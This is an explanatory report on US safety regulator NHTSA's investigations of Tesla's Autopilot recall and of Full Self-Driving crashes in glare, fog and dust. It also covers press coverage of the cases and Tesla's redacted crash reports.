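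Even these figures would leave some uncertainty. In its letter, NHTSA did not ask for mileage by type of road, so the crash rate could change just because drivers began using Autopilot more on highways and less in cities. The counts are also small. Under the usual statistical model for rare events, a count of 20 crashes is compatible with a true average of about 12 to 31, and the count of five override crashes with an average of about 2 to 12. Investigators would need data from a longer period to detect anything but a large effect, especially for a single crash type.

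NHTSA also asked for evidence that didn't depend on crash counts, including weekly numbers of hands-on-wheel warnings, strikes and suspensions, which could show whether updated cars were supervising drivers more closely. For each of the five parts, it asked whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of crashes the change would prevent, and whether it had tested the design on people. The agency asked which jobs at Tesla involved human factors, the study of how people use machines, and whether any had been vacant or abolished.

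### Installed on almost every car

By Tesla's count, the recall is nearly complete. In the first quarterly report, filed on May 1, 2024, 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 cars had received the remedy, or about 90 percent, according to NHTSA. Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach so many cars in under five months. The share passed 97 percent in October 2024 and reached 98.8 percent in January 2026, leaving 23,728 cars without the remedy.

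The completion rate is the share of recalled cars that have the remedy, were inspected and found not to need it, or were returned to inventory. A car counts as fixed even if the single-pull setting is turned off or the driver has covered the camera. The rate would still be 98.8 percent if the update had no effect on crashes.

### Tesla's position and the state of the query

Shepardson's *US probes Tesla recall of 2 million vehicles over Autopilot, citing concerns* (2024) reported the query for Reuters on April 26. It opened with the doubts about the recall, then covered the investigation that NHTSA had closed. Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024) highlighted the optional setting and the updates outside the recall, and noted that Tesla had not immediately responded to a request for comment. It is less clear how TechCrunch covered the query. AllSides credited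 TechCrunch with a finding from that day's documents about Tesla's weak engagement system, but that finding comes from the closed investigation.

Tesla told owners that their cars were safe to drive but acknowledged that misusing Autosteer could increase the risk of a collision. It said the driver operates the car whenever Autosteer is on and must keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to intervene. On this view, the remedy has to encourage responsible use, and a crash after the update does not by itself show that the remedy failed. NHTSA had set a stricter standard because it considered the misuse foreseeable, so the controls had to work even on inattentive drivers.

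Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving safety, was much harsher after reading the May letter. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". He also warned that other carmakers would start issuing inadequate remedies if NHTSA did not respond forcefully. The optional setting and the missing traction fix support his view that the remedy was minimal. His claim about Tesla's motives goes further than the letter, in which NHTSA raised concerns and asked questions without yet reaching a conclusion.

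Tesla faced fines of up to $135.8 million if it failed to respond to the letter by July 1, 2024, NBC Connecticut reported. Its first response arrived on the deadline. Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

Tesla sent more answers over the summer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), dated August 21, gave the company another week to answer the "remaining" questions, which covered the five parts of the remedy, the updates outside the recall and Tesla's use of human factors research. The mileage question was not among them, which implies that Tesla had already answered it. NHTSA may therefore have had the data to calculate crash rates since the summer of 2024, but it has not published any such rates. A second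 memo with the same title gave Tesla until September 4 to submit attachments about the updates outside the recall, because of technical problems with NHTSA's new online portal.

NHTSA's recall query, RQ24-009, is probably still open in December 2026, more than 31 months after it began and almost two years past the agency's eight-month target. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an independent list of the agency's cases, shows the query as open but does not date that status. No closing document has been found. That does not prove the query is open, but NHTSA does announce the end of long-running Tesla cases. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency closed a 2022 evaluation of those cars in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

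## Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA's Autopilot investigations were mainly about whether drivers were watching the road, but on October 17, 2024, the agency began investigating whether Tesla's cameras could detect the road in poor visibility. The preliminary evaluation, PE24-031, covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars with FSD. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

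The agency left out conditions that a car can handle by itself. In its first letter to Tesla that November, NHTSA explained that ordinary rain and darkness generally don't count, because the car has wipers and headlights. It also suspected that the drivers might not have known they were responsible for judging whether conditions were suitable for FSD.

### NHTSA's words under TechCrunch's name

*Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*, a Tom's Guide article on the new case, credits TechCrunch with a three-sentence passage about the crashes that NHTSA wrote. The passage appears in the agency's opening summary, and the only difference is that NHTSA put a comma after "fog".

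So some readers saw the regulator's wording presented as TechCrunch's reporting. TechCrunch may still have quoted the summary and named NHTSA, and Tom's Guide may have left out the agency's name. Tom's Guide doesn't name the TechCrunch writer, so there is no evidence that the passage appeared in Korosec's coverage. Wccftech, another technology site, quoted from the same passage and credited the agency.

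Tesla reported the crashes to NHTSA, NHTSA summarized the reports, and the news sites repeated the summary. The credit matters because a reader who saw the same facts on several sites might have mistaken them for independent confirmation.

Tom's Guide added details that the summary lacks. The fatal crash involved a Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The other three crashes involved Model 3s in 2024: one hit another car in a dust storm on a California highway, one crashed in Virginia on a cloudy day, and one hit a stationary object in fog in Ohio. The site also credited TechCrunch with reporting that NHTSA had opened an investigation of the Autopilot recall. It expected results in the visibility case around June 2025, based on the agency's usual eight months, but the preliminary evaluation took 17 months.

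### From a blinded camera to a late warning

FSD relies entirely on cameras. Teslas used to combine cameras with radar, which detects objects by bouncing radio waves off them and works much better than a camera in fog or dust. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed degradation detection, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor, and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

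For that function to prevent a crash when glare, fog or dust spoils the camera's view, the software first has to recognize the problem, which may be hard if a washed-out image looks like an empty road. It then has to decide whether to keep driving or hand over control, and it has to alert the driver. Finally, the driver has to look up, work out what is wrong and brake or steer.

At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 95 feet every second, so a warning two seconds before impact leaves the driver about 190 feet. That is too short a distance to stop in once reaction time is included.

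When NHTSA finished the preliminary evaluation, it reported in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that in the crashes ODI had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its view, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA did not say how many additional crashes there were.

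By then the agency had also narrowed its description of the suspected defect from a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, its wording in 2024, to a failure to detect that the system was impaired and to warn the driver appropriately, its description in 2026. The newer description allows for FSD being unable to drive through fog, provided it recognizes this early enough for a person to take over.

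A detector sensitive enough to react to every faint haze will also warn drivers or slow the car when the cameras can see well, and drivers may learn to ignore it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked how often the detector had been right, raised a false alarm or missed a real problem. It also asked about updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking, and whether these had made the software miss more.

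According to the letter, Tesla made one of the warnings less conspicuous in a 2024 update by changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent alert. NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether it had tested the effect on drivers' ability to respond.

### The upgrade in March 2026

On March 18, 2026, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002. The number of cars rose to 3,203,754 because the case now included model years 2025 and 2026. The number of crashes rose from four to nine, and the number of deaths stayed at one. The summary table lists two crashes with injuries but only one injury, and NHTSA doesn't explain the mismatch.

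Stories from different dates therefore give different totals. Tom's Guide reported four crashes in 2024. An Associated Press story that Newsday carried on March 19, 2026, reported nine, and CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* gave the same number. Each figure matches the NHTSA summary of its time. NHTSA's opening document for the engineering analysis also listed six recent, "potentially related" incidents that the agency planned to analyze. The Associated Press did not mention them. Adding them to get 15 would be premature, because the agency had not determined that they belonged in the count.

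The press differed more on what Tesla had conceded. Tesla had analyzed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that an update to degradation detection "may have affected" three of them had it been installed. CBT News wrote that the update may have prevented only three, while the Associated Press reported Tesla as saying that the three "would not have occurred". NHTSA's phrase is a much weaker claim, because an earlier warning could affect a crash just by giving the driver time to brake a little before impact. The estimate is also Tesla's own, and even on the most generous reading, the update would have made no difference to the other six crashes.

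Tesla started work on that update on June 28, 2024, a day after submitting its report of the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, and nearly four months before NHTSA opened its investigation. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA gave only the dates. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but it suspected that degradation detection was inadequate "both as originally deployed and later updated".

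Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told investigators that limits in its internal data and labeling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and ODI believed this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Owner complaints did not make up for this, since NHTSA listed none when it opened the engineering analysis. This kind of failure is harder for a driver to notice than running a red light, because someone who crashes in glare may never learn that the software failed too.

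NHTSA would also need mileage to calculate a crash rate. In July it asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode since July 2024, but not for mileage in glare, fog or dust, which would be more useful.

### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla's public answer to the glare problem is a technique it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, the company described this on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that glare would otherwise wash out.

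Fog and dust differ from glare because they scatter light before it reaches the lens, so better use of the sensor's readings can recover only part of the missing information. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla's claim was only about glare, while the investigation covers glare, fog and dust.

NHTSA had too little information to assess even the narrower claim. Its July letter asked for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the hardware and software versions that could use photon counting or already did. For each crash, Tesla had to say whether the car had photon counting and whether it would have helped. NHTSA asked separately about another update, the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", so a car could conceivably have one without the other.

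The fourth of the letter's 24 requests concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for every related email, meeting note and test record. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interpreted the request as being about Tesla's decision to remove radar. That is a fair reading of the letter, but the document is not public, and its title alone doesn't establish whether Tesla's engineers had warned against the decision.

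Investigators also quoted 15 examples of Tesla's marketing and of posts by the company and Musk, and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied that FSD could do more than it can. Tesla wrote, for example, that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Replying to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". These statements bear on the suspected defect because a driver who believes them has little reason to take over when visibility worsens.

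Tesla had until August 12 to answer NHTSA's requests. On August 6, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight included some of the most important requests, about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, and Tesla's changes to the software.

EA26-002 appears to be still open as of December 2026. The August memo is the latest known NHTSA document on the case, and the press does not seem to have reported a recall or closure. NHTSA aims to complete an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case means by September 2027.

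### Tesla's other cases in 2025 and 2026

A second FSD investigation, PE25-012, concerns how the software behaves when visibility is presumably adequate. NHTSA opened it on October 7, 2025, after linking 58 incidents to FSD, including crashes in which cars ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. It covers about 2.88 million cars. Electrek (2026) reported that by December the agency had 80 reported violations, with 62 from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and four from the media. Many drivers said their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

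Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. NHTSA repeatedly extended the deadline and in March was still granting more time for some answers, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). How far the case has moved since then is unclear.

Two other investigations ended in 2026 without a finding that required a recall. One concerned Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. NHTSA had about 100 crash reports, none involving an injury, an air bag deployment or a tow, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Most of the cars had hit objects such as parked vehicles, garage doors and gates at low speed. The agency closed the case in April, after Tesla had released several updates, including some to help the software detect blocked cameras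 and to reduce errors from snow or condensation.

The other was the 2022 investigation of unexpected braking. Reuters reported that NHTSA closed it on July 2, the same day the agency sent Tesla its letter about visibility.

NHTSA dropped a case with about 100 crashes and escalated one with nine. This fits how ODI weighs risk, since a pedestrian's death is far more severe than a scraped garage door.

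Newer cases involve Tesla's robotaxis. In September 2026, NHTSA began examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as compliant with federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, it began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

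### What reporters can learn from redacted crash reports

Reporters who want more detail than NHTSA's summaries provide can look up the crash reports that Tesla files under the Standing General Order. However, Tesla redacts the narrative, the software version and whether the car was inside its intended operating conditions in virtually all of these reports, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation for Electrek. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla accounts for roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, so its redactions hide these details in most of the national record.

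The city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time remain visible in the reports. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone and searches local news for a fatal crash that matches the time, city and vehicle. This has connected reports to deaths that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched a report to a crash on Route 55 that killed a school board member. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further cases.

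The headlines use "Autopilot/FSD" and "Autopilot or FSD", and reporters often cannot tell which system was involved because the software version is hidden. The order covers any use within the 30 seconds before a crash, so "engaged" does not necessarily mean that the system was driving at the moment of impact. A match can establish that driver assistance was on shortly before a fatal crash, but not that it caused the crash.

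The missing narrative is especially damaging in the visibility case, because a reporter might learn from weather records that there was fog, but not whether the software detected it or when it alerted the driver. NHTSA can request the car's logs and video. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first answers confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. Tesla made another such request in March 2026, for data on eight reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

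NHTSA published report numbers for only seven of the nine crashes that led it to upgrade the investigation. It learned of the other two from Tesla, and without their numbers, reporters have no easy way to find even redacted accounts of them.
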